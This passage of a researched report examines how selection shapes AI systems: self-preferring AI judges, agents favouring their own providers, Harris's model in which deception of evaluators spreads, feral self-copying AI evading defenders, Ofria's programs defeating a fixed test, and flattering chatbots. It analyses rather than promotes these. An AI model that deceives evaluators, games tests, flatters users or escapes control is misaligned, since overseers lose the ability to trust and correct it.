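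Developers can deliberately remove a single trait, as OpenAI tried to do with the teasers in GPT-5.3 Instant. To keep a trait out of the next model, they have to find its cause before training begins, which OpenAI failed to do with the goblins.

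## AI systems that judge, choose and build other AI systems

Developers increasingly have AI models check and build other models. Language models grade answers, choose between products, review code and help design their successors. If a model doing this work favours models like itself, that preference creates a selection pressure, whether or not the model aims to survive.

### Judges that rate their own answers

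Many developers use a language model to grade other models' answers because human graders are slow and expensive. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested three models on summaries. They found that leading models show self-preference, meaning that they rate their own text above other text that human annotators consider equally good. All three models could also recognise their own text more often than chance. When the researchers trained the models to be better or worse at this, self-preference rose or fell with it, which suggests that the models favoured the text partly because they recognised it.

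But a judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Suppose it picks its own answer in 70 of 100 comparisons with a weaker model, and an answer key shows that its answer was better in 65. Compared with an even split, the judge seems to have a bias of 20 points, but it favoured itself by only 5 points more than the answer key justifies. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that early tests didn't separate bias from better answers, so a strong model could seem biased just by judging correctly. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, add that many studies drew judges and contestants from the same pool of models, so each judge faced different opponents.

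Better controls have reduced AI judges' measured preference for their own answers but have not eliminated it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) surveys this work. Roytburg and colleagues found that only about half of the reported cases remained after comparison with each judge's general voting pattern. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that strong judges mostly preferred their own answers on checkable tasks because those answers were right. Yang and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of answers of equal quality and found that eight leaned towards their own answers and nine leaned against them.

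Familiarity may explain much of the remaining bias. According to Żatuchin's survey, Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own writing is usually very predictable to that model. This explanation makes little difference to selection, because a successor built from the same weights or data will probably write in a familiar way and score higher too. Awuni and colleagues never let a judge score its own output, and models from the judge's family still gained 3.4 to 8.4 points.

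Self-preference favours the family of models that already does more of the judging, and the advantage grows with its share. Suppose two families are equally good, and every judge picks its own family in 54 of 100 comparisons. If each family does half of the judging, the preferences cancel out. If one family does 60 per cent of the judging, it wins 50.8 per cent of comparisons, about 3 per cent more than its rival. If it does 90 per cent, it wins 53.2 per cent, about 14 per cent more than its rival.

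### A shared taste for AI-written text

The same bias can work against people. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Because the AI-written descriptions may be better, the researchers also asked human assistants to choose without knowing who had written each one. They counted a preference as bias only where the models chose AI-written text more often than the humans did.

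| Author of the product description | How often AI judges chose it over the human one | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77–95% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55–76% | 29% |

Both descriptions were of the same product, so its quality can't explain the difference. But the human judges were a small group of research assistants, and other shoppers might choose differently.

Żatuchin used the same data to find out whether each model also preferred its own writing to that of other models. Each of the five models had judged text from all five, and he described the share of choices that went to the model-written text as

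$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a* measures how much judges in general favour writer *i*'s text, and *b* measures how much judge *j* favours AI-written text in general. *γ* is the extra preference when the writer and the judge are the same model, and *e* is the remainder. For products, the models chose their own text 78.8 per cent of the time and the other models' text 77.5 per cent of the time, so *γ* was 1.3 points. Across all three kinds of item it was 1.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would almost certainly have detected a *γ* of 5 points.

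AI judges and people differed by 41 to 59 points on GPT-4's product descriptions, so the models' shared taste was far stronger than any preference for their own writing. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and has a commercial interest in this result, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the analysis. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

A taste shared by AI systems gives AI-written material an advantage over human writing, and so creates more work for AI, but it doesn't favour any single lineage. If shopping assistants choose the AI-written description 86 per cent of the time and people choose it 36 per cent of the time, AI-written descriptions win more than half of all choices once assistants make more than 28 per cent of them. A seller would then benefit from having AI write the descriptions, even though most human customers prefer human-written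 ones.

Models also seem to favour AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for open-ended advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in most of the recommendation lists, and usually came first when it did. When they changed only a job's title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10 per cent. Such advice could draw money and students towards AI, although the experiments did not track anyone who took it.

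### The suppliers that coding agents choose

A coding agent, which writes and edits software with little supervision, often has to decide which outside services a new program will use. If it picks its own developer's services, each program that uses them brings that developer more business. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measured, in percentage points, how much agents favour their own developers' services. It repeated the test using different software to run the agents, to check that the results did not depend on that software.

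| Model | Bias towards its own provider, in OpenCode | In OpenAI's Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +39.2 | +37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | +16.3 | +8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | +18.2 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | +6.9 | +9.5 |

All four models favoured their own provider in both programs, and no difference between the programs was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Each company's smaller model was more biased, so the bias doesn't seem to require much capability.

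This preference is closer to a self-promoting trait than a judge's taste in prose is, because it can directly increase the use of the developer's products. Some of it may reflect merit, since a model may know its own provider's services best and write more reliable code for them, which would also benefit the customer. The figures measure what the agents wrote, not how long anyone kept using it. If programmers publish the code and later models train on it, those models may learn to treat the same supplier as the normal choice.

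### How much of AI development AI does

Judging and choosing affect which AI systems people use, while building affects what the next systems are like. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of this building its models do. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted the lines that went into its production code and that it could trace to Claude. It calls this a cautious measure because the count misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that ordinary software generated automatically. Code per engineer rose eightfold, but lines measure only quantity, and Anthropic says this rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

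A later measure covers research as well as code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. That figure is for August, and the share in February was below 1 per cent. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic rated internal records, including Slack messages, on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. "Leads" is the second-highest level, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached the top level, where the AI would also find the problem and put its solution into use without human involvement.

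Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

A similar difficulty affects some of the earlier results. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had led a session with Claude off course, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for the best model of April 2026. To check the judge, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20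 per cent of the time. This shows that the judge doesn't favour Claude regardless of quality, but the check could miss a bias of several points that raised both the 51 and 64 per cent figures.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the research organisation METR, is an early outside check on the overall picture and draws on internal evidence that Anthropic shared. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Readers can't fully assess these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also said that much of that evidence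 had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports more uneven progress. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded on their own at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. This may reflect how good the agents are, how much the researchers have come to depend on them, or both.

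None of these figures measures how much of a model's character carries over to the next model. Code written by Claude would count as AI-led work whether or not it affects how the next model behaves. Claude could write a thousand lines that only make training faster, or twenty lines that decide which answers earn reward and so could change the next model's behaviour a great deal.

### Harris's tree of designs

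Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks what would happen in the long run if AI systems designed all their own successors. Standard models of evolution assume that mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. But an AI designs its successor on purpose, the successor may have little in common with it, and the process is unlikely to return to an earlier design. Harris therefore replaces random mutation with a tree of programs, in which each program branches to the programs it might design.

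People cannot control which successors a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power to give them. That allocation is the program's fitness. If *y* is the amount of computing power behind each program, one generation follows from another by the rule

$$y_m(t+1) = \sum_n Q_{mn}\, f_n\, y_n(t)$$

where *f* is the fitness that people assign to parent *n*, and *Q* is the probability that this parent proposes successor *m*. People control *f*, and the programs determine *Q*.

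One might expect average fitness to rise under this rule, since people give more to the programs that score well. A classic theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher says that it does if offspring are exactly like their parents:

$$\Delta \bar{f} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\bar{f}} \ge 0$$

This is the Price equation with fitness as the trait and no change in transmission. When AI systems redesign their successors, the transmission term can be large and negative. In the simplest case, every program proposes a single successor, so people have nothing to choose between, and fitness can fall to zero if each design is worse than the last. Harris grants that it seems odd for an AI to design less intelligent successors, but notes that a temporary fall could be necessary for later success.

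What decides the outcome instead is a quantity that Harris calls the *lineage exponent*. Give a program one unit of computing power, let *Z*(*s*) be the total that its descendants hold after *s* generations, and take the average growth factor per generation over a very long time:

$$g = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z(s)^{1/s}$$

A program can score badly today and still have a high exponent if its descendants score well. A child's exponent can't exceed its parent's, because the parent's already reflects the best that any branch of its descendants will achieve. If the exponent exists for every program, any branch whose exponent falls below the original ancestor's eventually shrinks to a negligible share.

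### A lineage that starts in last place

Suppose a company begins with three programs, A, B and C, and gives each a third of its computing power. A scores best but is poor at designing successors. B proposes only exact copies of itself. C scores worst but is good at design. Each program proposes one successor per generation, and a program's fitness is the factor by which people multiply its computing power.

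| Lineage | Fitness in successive generations | Share after 1 | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 | Lineage exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5, 1.2, then always 1.0 | 42% | 35% | 23% | 5% | 1.0 |
| B | always 1.2 | 33% | 34% | 31% | 17% | 1.2 |
| C | 0.9, 1.2, then always 1.5 | 25% | 31% | 46% | 78% | 1.5 |

C's lineage wins because its successors do well, even though C itself had the lowest score and lost ground in the first generation. The outcome would be the same whether C was good at designing useful successors or at designing ones that impress the people who allocate resources.

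The result also requires the company to keep more than the single best program after the first generation. Otherwise it would be left with A, whose descendants soon stop improving their position. Real developers often keep only one or two winners, so they may discard a lineage with good long-term prospects before its advantage appears.

### Locked copies

Harris shows that fitness does reach its maximum under two further assumptions. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, which Harris calls *η-locking*, is that every program has at least some fixed probability, *η*, of proposing a *locked copy*, which has the same fitness as the program but produces only copies of itself.

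Suppose A in the example puts a tenth of its first generation's resources into a locked copy of itself. That copy keeps A's fitness of 1.5 for ever, so it grows as fast as C's later descendants. A's family then levels off at about 17 per cent of the total instead of disappearing, although its new designs are as poor as before.

The general proof is similar. It starts from any fitness level just below the maximum. Programs above that level keep adding to a stock of locked copies that are also above it and never get worse. The rest of the population can't grow faster than the chosen level allows, so the stock eventually makes up nearly the whole population. The argument fails if fitness has no upper limit, because a new design can then score so well that it outnumbers all the older copies, while most of its other successors are useless.

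A company can produce something like a locked copy, without the AI acting to preserve itself, by keeping its old model and entering it in the next comparison. OpenAI had this option when it returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o. The analogy is imperfect because a locked copy in the theoretical model keeps its fitness forever, whereas a company's standards rise and an old model soon gets fewer resources. Locking also has the drawback that, in the long run, almost the whole population consists of copies that have stopped designing anything new.

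### When fitness and benefit come apart

A system with high fitness may benefit people or harm them. Harris proves that, under the two assumptions, the expected benefit approaches the level typical of the fittest programs, provided that benefit varies smoothly with fitness and has a lower limit. If a single bad program can cause unlimited harm, this result is not guaranteed, because even a very rare failure can outweigh everything else.

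Harris then divides fitness into two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the system. He assumes that the two add together and that programs develop them independently, so total fitness can reach its maximum only if both parts do. If capability can contribute up to 1.4 and deception up to 0.1, evolution will still push deception to its limit, even though it supplies only a fifteenth of the total. If deception contributed less, this would probably happen more slowly, but deception would still reach its limit.

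These assumptions favour the pessimistic result, because deception can lower fitness if evaluators catch it often enough. Deception might also make it harder to design good successors. Harris leaves out communication between AI systems, systems that adapt their designs to what people do, and successors that combine code from several parents, which are already common.

Harris's proof doesn't depend on the second part being deception. Any other feature that independently adds to fitness would reach its limit too, including a writing style familiar to AI judges. This matters for his proposed remedy, which is to allocate resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. He expects such tests to remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, though systems could still exploit flaws in the tests. A test with a fixed answer key is objective in this sense. A language model that grades open-ended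 answers is also automatic, but it has its own biases, and selection would favour systems whose answers match them.

### Whether a later check removes the bias

Whether an independent check corrects an AI judge's self-preference depends on what the check does. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of equally good designs and picks its own family's design in 54 of them. Human reviewers then reject every chosen design with a serious fault, which removes a tenth of those from each family. About 49 designs from the judge's family and 41 from the other remain, so the ratio is unchanged. The reviewers have removed faulty designs but can't correct the bias, because they never saw the designs that the judge turned down.

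If a coding agent picks its own provider's service, ordinary software tests show only whether the program works. A working program will pass even if a rival's service would have worked as well for less money.

People can reduce the effect of the judge's bias by deciding some of the pairs again. If they did this for a random quarter of the pairs, without knowing which family each design came from and with no preference of their own, the gap between the families would fall from 8 points to 6. They could also use the sample to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it in the other pairs, so even a small sample could help beyond the pairs it includes.

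The second judge must also have different biases from the first. A panel of models from several developers could cancel out much of each model's bias toward its own family. It would do little for people competing with AI, because all five models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment favoured AI-written product descriptions. The check on that shared bias has to come from people or from results that don't depend on any judge's preferences, such as whether a program runs or a customer returns the product.

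Anthropic relies on several layers of checking, many of them automated. Claude reviews proposed changes to the company's code, and human review has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 decisions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious.

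This may be a sensible way to find dangerous actions, which tend to stand out. It is poorly suited to finding a slight preference for Claude's own way of doing things, since no single decision would look serious enough to reach a person. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. The outside evaluators could look for such a preference by randomly sampling Claude's choices between its own work and someone else's, including the work it rejected, and asking people to choose again.

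## Whether human control over what is kept prevents the effect

People decide which AI systems to train, release and retire, even when other AI systems help them judge. Boudry and Friederich see this control as the main reason not to expect evolution to produce selfish AI. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but dog breeding meets them too and has produced many meek and obedient animals.

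### Degrees of Darwinian selection

The argument uses Godfrey-Smith's idea of *Darwinian spaces*. Populations that meet Lewontin's minimum conditions can resemble the textbook case of natural selection more or less closely. The resemblance depends, for example, on how accurately offspring copy their parents, whether small changes tend to have small effects on fitness, and how far success comes from an individual's own features instead of luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because, although some spread more than others, they have no source of new variants.

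| | Textbook natural selection | AI development, according to Boudry and Friederich |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Mostly small, undirected changes | Planned changes, including large leaps and designs from scratch |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many sources, because companies borrow from one another |
| Choice of survivors | Nobody chooses | People choose, with some foresight |

Boudry and Friederich consider the choice of survivors the most important difference, because a person who chooses them can direct evolution even if the variants arise at random. They argue that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but his conclusion about selfishness relies on how animals evolved under *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses. Hendrycks set this difference aside because it matters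 little in biological theory, but it matters a great deal when forecasting which traits will spread.

Borrowing between companies is weaker support for Boudry and Friederich's case. They say that natural selection "loses traction" when innovations spread across lineages. But as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out, bacteria often become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes from unrelated bacteria, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. If rival companies train their models on each other's outputs, no single lineage may dominate, but a behaviour can spread to every lineage sooner.

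### Control of reproduction

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats meet this test only partly, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have met the test so far. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making altered copies of itself.

Breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding, so aggression towards people lowers a dog's fitness. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat signs of selfishness or deceit in AI the same way. They claim only that the traits of a domesticated system depend on what its breeders want, not that domestication makes AI safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

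Competition between breeders need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the company. Boudry and Friederich give nuclear power as a similar example.

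These comparisons work best for faults that are easy to see. Plane crashes are widely reported and are clearly failures. A chatbot that prolongs conversations causes no such event, and some users may rate it more highly for doing so.

Boudry and Friederich grant that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and because engineers can't fully understand how it works. They reply that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without understanding genetics. But by their own account, breeders sometimes got traits they didn't want. For example, one new potato variety was poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again.

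### Choosing by an imperfect sign

Darwin described two ways people change plants and animals through selection. In *methodical selection*, a breeder aims at a particular result. In *unconscious selection*, people simply keep the individuals they like best, and the breed changes without anyone planning it. Darwin added that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". For a company choosing between chatbots, the visible characters are test scores, ratings and whether users return.

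Suppose a company compares many versions of a chatbot by how often users return. Quality accounts for four-fifths of the variance in return rates, and hooks, such as hinting at another tip to come, account for the other fifth. If quality and hooks vary independently and follow normal distributions, a version whose return rate is 5 points above average will typically get 4 of those points from quality and 1 from hooks. Keeping that version improves quality but also selects for hooks. If later versions inherit both, repeated rounds of testing will increase both. The company could avoid selecting for hooks by counting them and comparing only versions that use them equally often.

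Human control over which systems are kept doesn't rule out a self-promoting trait if people judge the systems by a measure that the trait raises. OpenAI controlled every step of the April 2025 GPT-4o update and still released a version that flattered its users.

The person who controls reproduction is well placed to correct such mistakes, but has to recognise them first. Boudry and Friederich mock the idea that cocker spaniels' genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears. The idea adds nothing to the ordinary explanation that people like floppy ears. That explanation is complete because the breeder sees the ears and wants them. But if a company measures how often users return and never reads their conversations, its wish for satisfied users explains why it ran the test, but not why its chatbot now ends every answer with a hint.

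In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry extends the argument to systems that people select for engagement. He compares them to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible, and says that the harm comes from human intentions such as making a profit. This is convincing when a company knowingly keeps a feature that makes people use the system compulsively, but it doesn't cover a company that mistakes the resulting use for satisfaction.

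Boudry also writes that pressure from companies, regulators and consumers has made AI systems obedient, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". He offers this as evidence of domestication, and it is good evidence against an instinct for dominance. But flattery can get a chatbot used more than its quality justifies, even if the chatbot has no such instinct. The domestication argument is therefore much stronger against Hendrycks's fear of selfish systems than against the claim that selection favours self-promoting traits in general.

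### Many breeders or an ecology

Müller and colleagues set out their breeder and ecosystem scenarios in PNAS in April 2026. The breeder scenario is much the same as domestication. They warned that current trends were pushing AI towards the ecosystem scenario, in which people lose control of reproduction. Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to the journal, and Müller and colleagues replied in July.

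Both sides agree that blind selection of AI systems would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether it is near. Much of the disagreement is about whether to call selection blind when many people choose for different reasons.

Boudry's essay quotes their objection that domestication presumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so "many selectors (users, hobbyists, competitors) shape fitness". They think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a platform that adopts its model may then select for engagement or for getting past content filters. Criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Traits that the company removed could then return.

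Boudry calls this breeding by many breeders. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the separate and often unconscious decisions of thousands of people. People bred dogs in many different directions, and he argues that similarly varied criteria make it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish.

Either label fits the facts, but whichever we use, the traits that spread will depend on how far the selectors' criteria overlap. People who wanted dogs for hunting, herding or company presumably all rejected dogs that bit them, so docility could spread in nearly every breed. Similarly, a school, a shop and a games company may want very different chatbots, but if all three keep whichever version brings more people back, they will all favour features that draw users back.

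Where criteria differ, a trait can survive in one part of the market after disappearing from the rest. Suppose a habit gives systems a 6 per cent advantage everywhere. Platforms with a tenth of all use don't correct it, while developers elsewhere remove it from a tenth of its carriers each cycle. If half the systems in each group start with the habit and the groups don't exchange models, then after fifty cycles about 95 per cent of systems on the platforms that don't correct it have the habit, compared with 3 per cent elsewhere. Systems with the habit then account for roughly 12 per cent of all use. Boudry is right that the habit doesn't take over, but the developers who correct it can't eliminate it from the whole market, and its share will grow if the other platforms attract more users.

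The two sides also classify particular systems differently. Müller and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of a technique that is "edging closer" to an ecosystem. This program keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write a new version of one of them, and tests the result. The changes can make the agents better at writing further changes. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He seems right, but the breeding relies on an automated score, so any trick that raises the score would spread along with real skill.

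### Capability, control and rare failures

According to Müller and colleagues, animal breeding is reassuring only because breeders selected traits that did not affect their control over the animals. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep in a field. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that AI differs because people select it for cognitive ability and so may weaken their own control. It adds that a system can manipulate others without being intelligent, as the rabies virus does when it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects.

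Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. This example shows that greater ability in a narrow task doesn't produce a desire to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent can change files and run programs. A more capable agent could be harder to check even if it doesn't want anything, because fewer people can follow its work.

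In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and so can't rule out rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders always worked this way until genetic engineering. That is true, but selection by outward behaviour can remove common faults and leave rare ones, which matter more when a system has many copies. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault. In 100 million conversations after release, the model would fail about 1,000 times.

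Boudry makes a more radical objection in the same essay, arguing that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it does. Deception in biology does involve a stake, he says, because a moth whose wings mislead predators leaves more offspring. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that face pressure to survive.

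This argument leaves out the outer loop, in which companies compare whole trained models and build on the winner. The flattering version of GPT-4o spread because people in the live test had liked it, although OpenAI soon withdrew it. Boudry may still be right that the model didn't want to spread, but selection can act without any such desire, as it does on the moth.

The exchange ended partly in a dispute about caution. Müller and colleagues say that when experts disagree and the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable policy is to prepare for the worst. Boudry objects that this ignores the benefits people lose by not using a technology. He says that opposition to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop, left tens of thousands of children with stunted growth or blindness from a lack of vitamin A. He still supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban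 the release of self-replicating AI agents.

### Tierra

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a simulated computer built by the biologist Thomas Ray, in which nobody chose which programs survived. Ray put a single program into its memory, made up of 80 instructions and able only to copy itself. Tierra gave each program a little processor time in turn and introduced occasional copying errors. Once the memory was 80 per cent full, it deleted programs, starting mainly with the oldest and those that made the most mistakes.

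Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. In one case, a mutation changed a marker in the middle of a program, which made the program miscalculate where it ended. It copied only its first 45 instructions and left out the copying code. The shortened copy couldn't reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run each other's code, so it used a neighbour's copying instructions.

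Programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to this parasite, and a parasite of 51 instructions later overcame it. Other programs, called *hyper-parasites*, began to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, some of which could reproduce only next to similar programs. Cheats of 27 instructions later invaded by placing themselves between these cooperating neighbours.

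None of these programs had a goal, and Ray designed only the ability to copy. This is strong evidence that exploitation can evolve in very simple systems once they reproduce by themselves. It is weaker evidence about how AI systems might start reproducing by themselves, because Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand.

Ray still influenced the outcome through the rules of the environment. When every program received the same amount of processor time, small programs had an advantage. When he gave large programs more time for each instruction, programs usually grew, reaching more than 23,000 instructions in one run. So people who no longer choose the survivors can still affect which traits succeed by deciding what resources are available and on what terms.

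Thomas Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly because he feared that programs evolving on real machines could be hard to eradicate. He also thought ordinary software was too brittle to evolve, since almost any random change stops a program from working. This brittleness may be a weaker barrier to evolution in AI agents. Written instructions and stored notes determine much of an agent's behaviour, and a language model can usually still follow an instruction after someone has changed a few words.

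### If AI systems go feral

Animals become feral when they escape human control and choose their own mates again. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves and competed for computing power without supervision could become selfish and dangerous. Some current systems have copied themselves in tests, but a lasting population would also have to obtain computing power and survive people's attempts to remove it. Boudry thinks it plausible that AI systems will go feral at some point, either by accident or because someone releases them maliciously.

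He doesn't expect this to end the world. Computer viruses have spread for decades, some of them built to alter their own code, and defenders have kept up well enough to prevent a catastrophe. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts. A reader commenting on his essay adds that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so feral AI might keep some of its docility too. That docility would protect people only as long as it didn't reduce a system's chances of survival.

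The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for ways to escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. It recommends control that is "absolute and complete". Suppose each feral program makes three copies of itself and defenders destroy 70 per cent of the copies. Each program then leaves 0.9 successors on average, so the population shrinks. A variant that hides well enough to lose only 60 per cent of its copies leaves 1.2 successors and spreads. Imperfect control can therefore succeed, as it did against smallpox, but only if the population dies out before such a variant appears.

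Boudry and Friederich point out that systems able to reproduce by themselves might plan their own development, which would not be blind selection either. This is not reassuring, because deception can still increase in Harris's model of self-designing programs, where people have no control over the designs.

### Thresholds for evolution

Rana and Singh want regulators to assess whether a system, together with the software around it, contains everything it needs to evolve. They list five properties to check. Their list gives a mixed result for the invented chatbot with the hints.

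| Property | Does the chatbot with the hints have it? |
|---|---|
| Makes copies or starts new instances by itself | No, the company decides |
| Passes on lasting features such as prompts, memories or code | Yes, through its weights and conversations |
| Has a source of variation | Yes, whenever engineers retrain it |
| Faces selection, for example by engagement or market success | Yes, by returning users |
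| Can reach browsers, cloud services or other outside systems | Not as described |

Rana and Singh would ban agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Developers would have to log risky actions, test whether each variant of an agent still lets people shut it down in unfamiliar conditions, and sign each variant so that they could revoke it. These rules would make the ecosystem scenario less likely, but the company with the hinting chatbot could follow them all and still pick the wrong version in its A/B test. The rules also set no limit on variation or selection, so regulators would still have to decide how much of each to allow.

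Their proposed *lineage records* would help in both scenarios. Developers would record where prompts, memories, adapted models and reward models came from and how each version used them. OpenAI took months to trace its models' references to goblins back to a reward for one personality. With complete records, engineers could at least see immediately which later models had used the same reward or answers produced under it.

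### Safety tests as selection

Safety testing is another way people select among AI models. Developers release the models that pass and retrain or discard those that fail, which selects against any dangerous trait the tests detect. It also favours traits that help a model pass without making it safe.

The computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured it in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

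Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The programs evolved so that they only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster in the main environment. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main population and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

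Boudry and Friederich say that explaining selfish AI by deception is close to circular, because a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. They add that the change would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Ofria's programs are a counterexample to the charge of circularity. They had no intentions, and behaviour that defeated the test spread because the programs that had it survived. The experiment also supports the second point, because Ofria noticed the behaviour. He was watching how the programs behaved outside the test, and they went through far more generations than AI models have.

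Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied repeated testing in a population of abstract models. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on the model's test score and another for its true value to the world. A belief is *deceptive* if it raises the score but has negative value. Models with higher scores leave more copies.

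The outcome depends mainly on *ρ*, the correlation between the two numbers. In the simplest version, where both follow normal distributions centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$R = \frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{2\pi}$$

This gives 25 per cent if the test is unrelated to true value, about 10 per cent if *ρ* is 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect. With an unrelated test, selection raised the share to about 35 per cent. When *ρ* was 0.8, some deceptive beliefs could still become fixed (held by every model in the population), and their number varied from run to run. Selecting more strongly by test score made the population settle faster but hardly changed its final state.

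The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for real safety tests. A test with that correlation would be quite good. Under the same normal distributions, about 9 per cent of beliefs that score one standard deviation above average would be harmful, compared with 28 per cent at a correlation of 0.5.

Eicher then added a cluster of harmful beliefs that scored as well on the test as the good ones. When this cluster supplied a tenth of all beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32 per cent of the total at the end. Comparing these two figures overstates the rise, because the other clusters also contained some deceptive beliefs. But the mechanism is plausible. The test removes beliefs that score poorly, including harmless ones, and harmful beliefs that score well take up some of the space.

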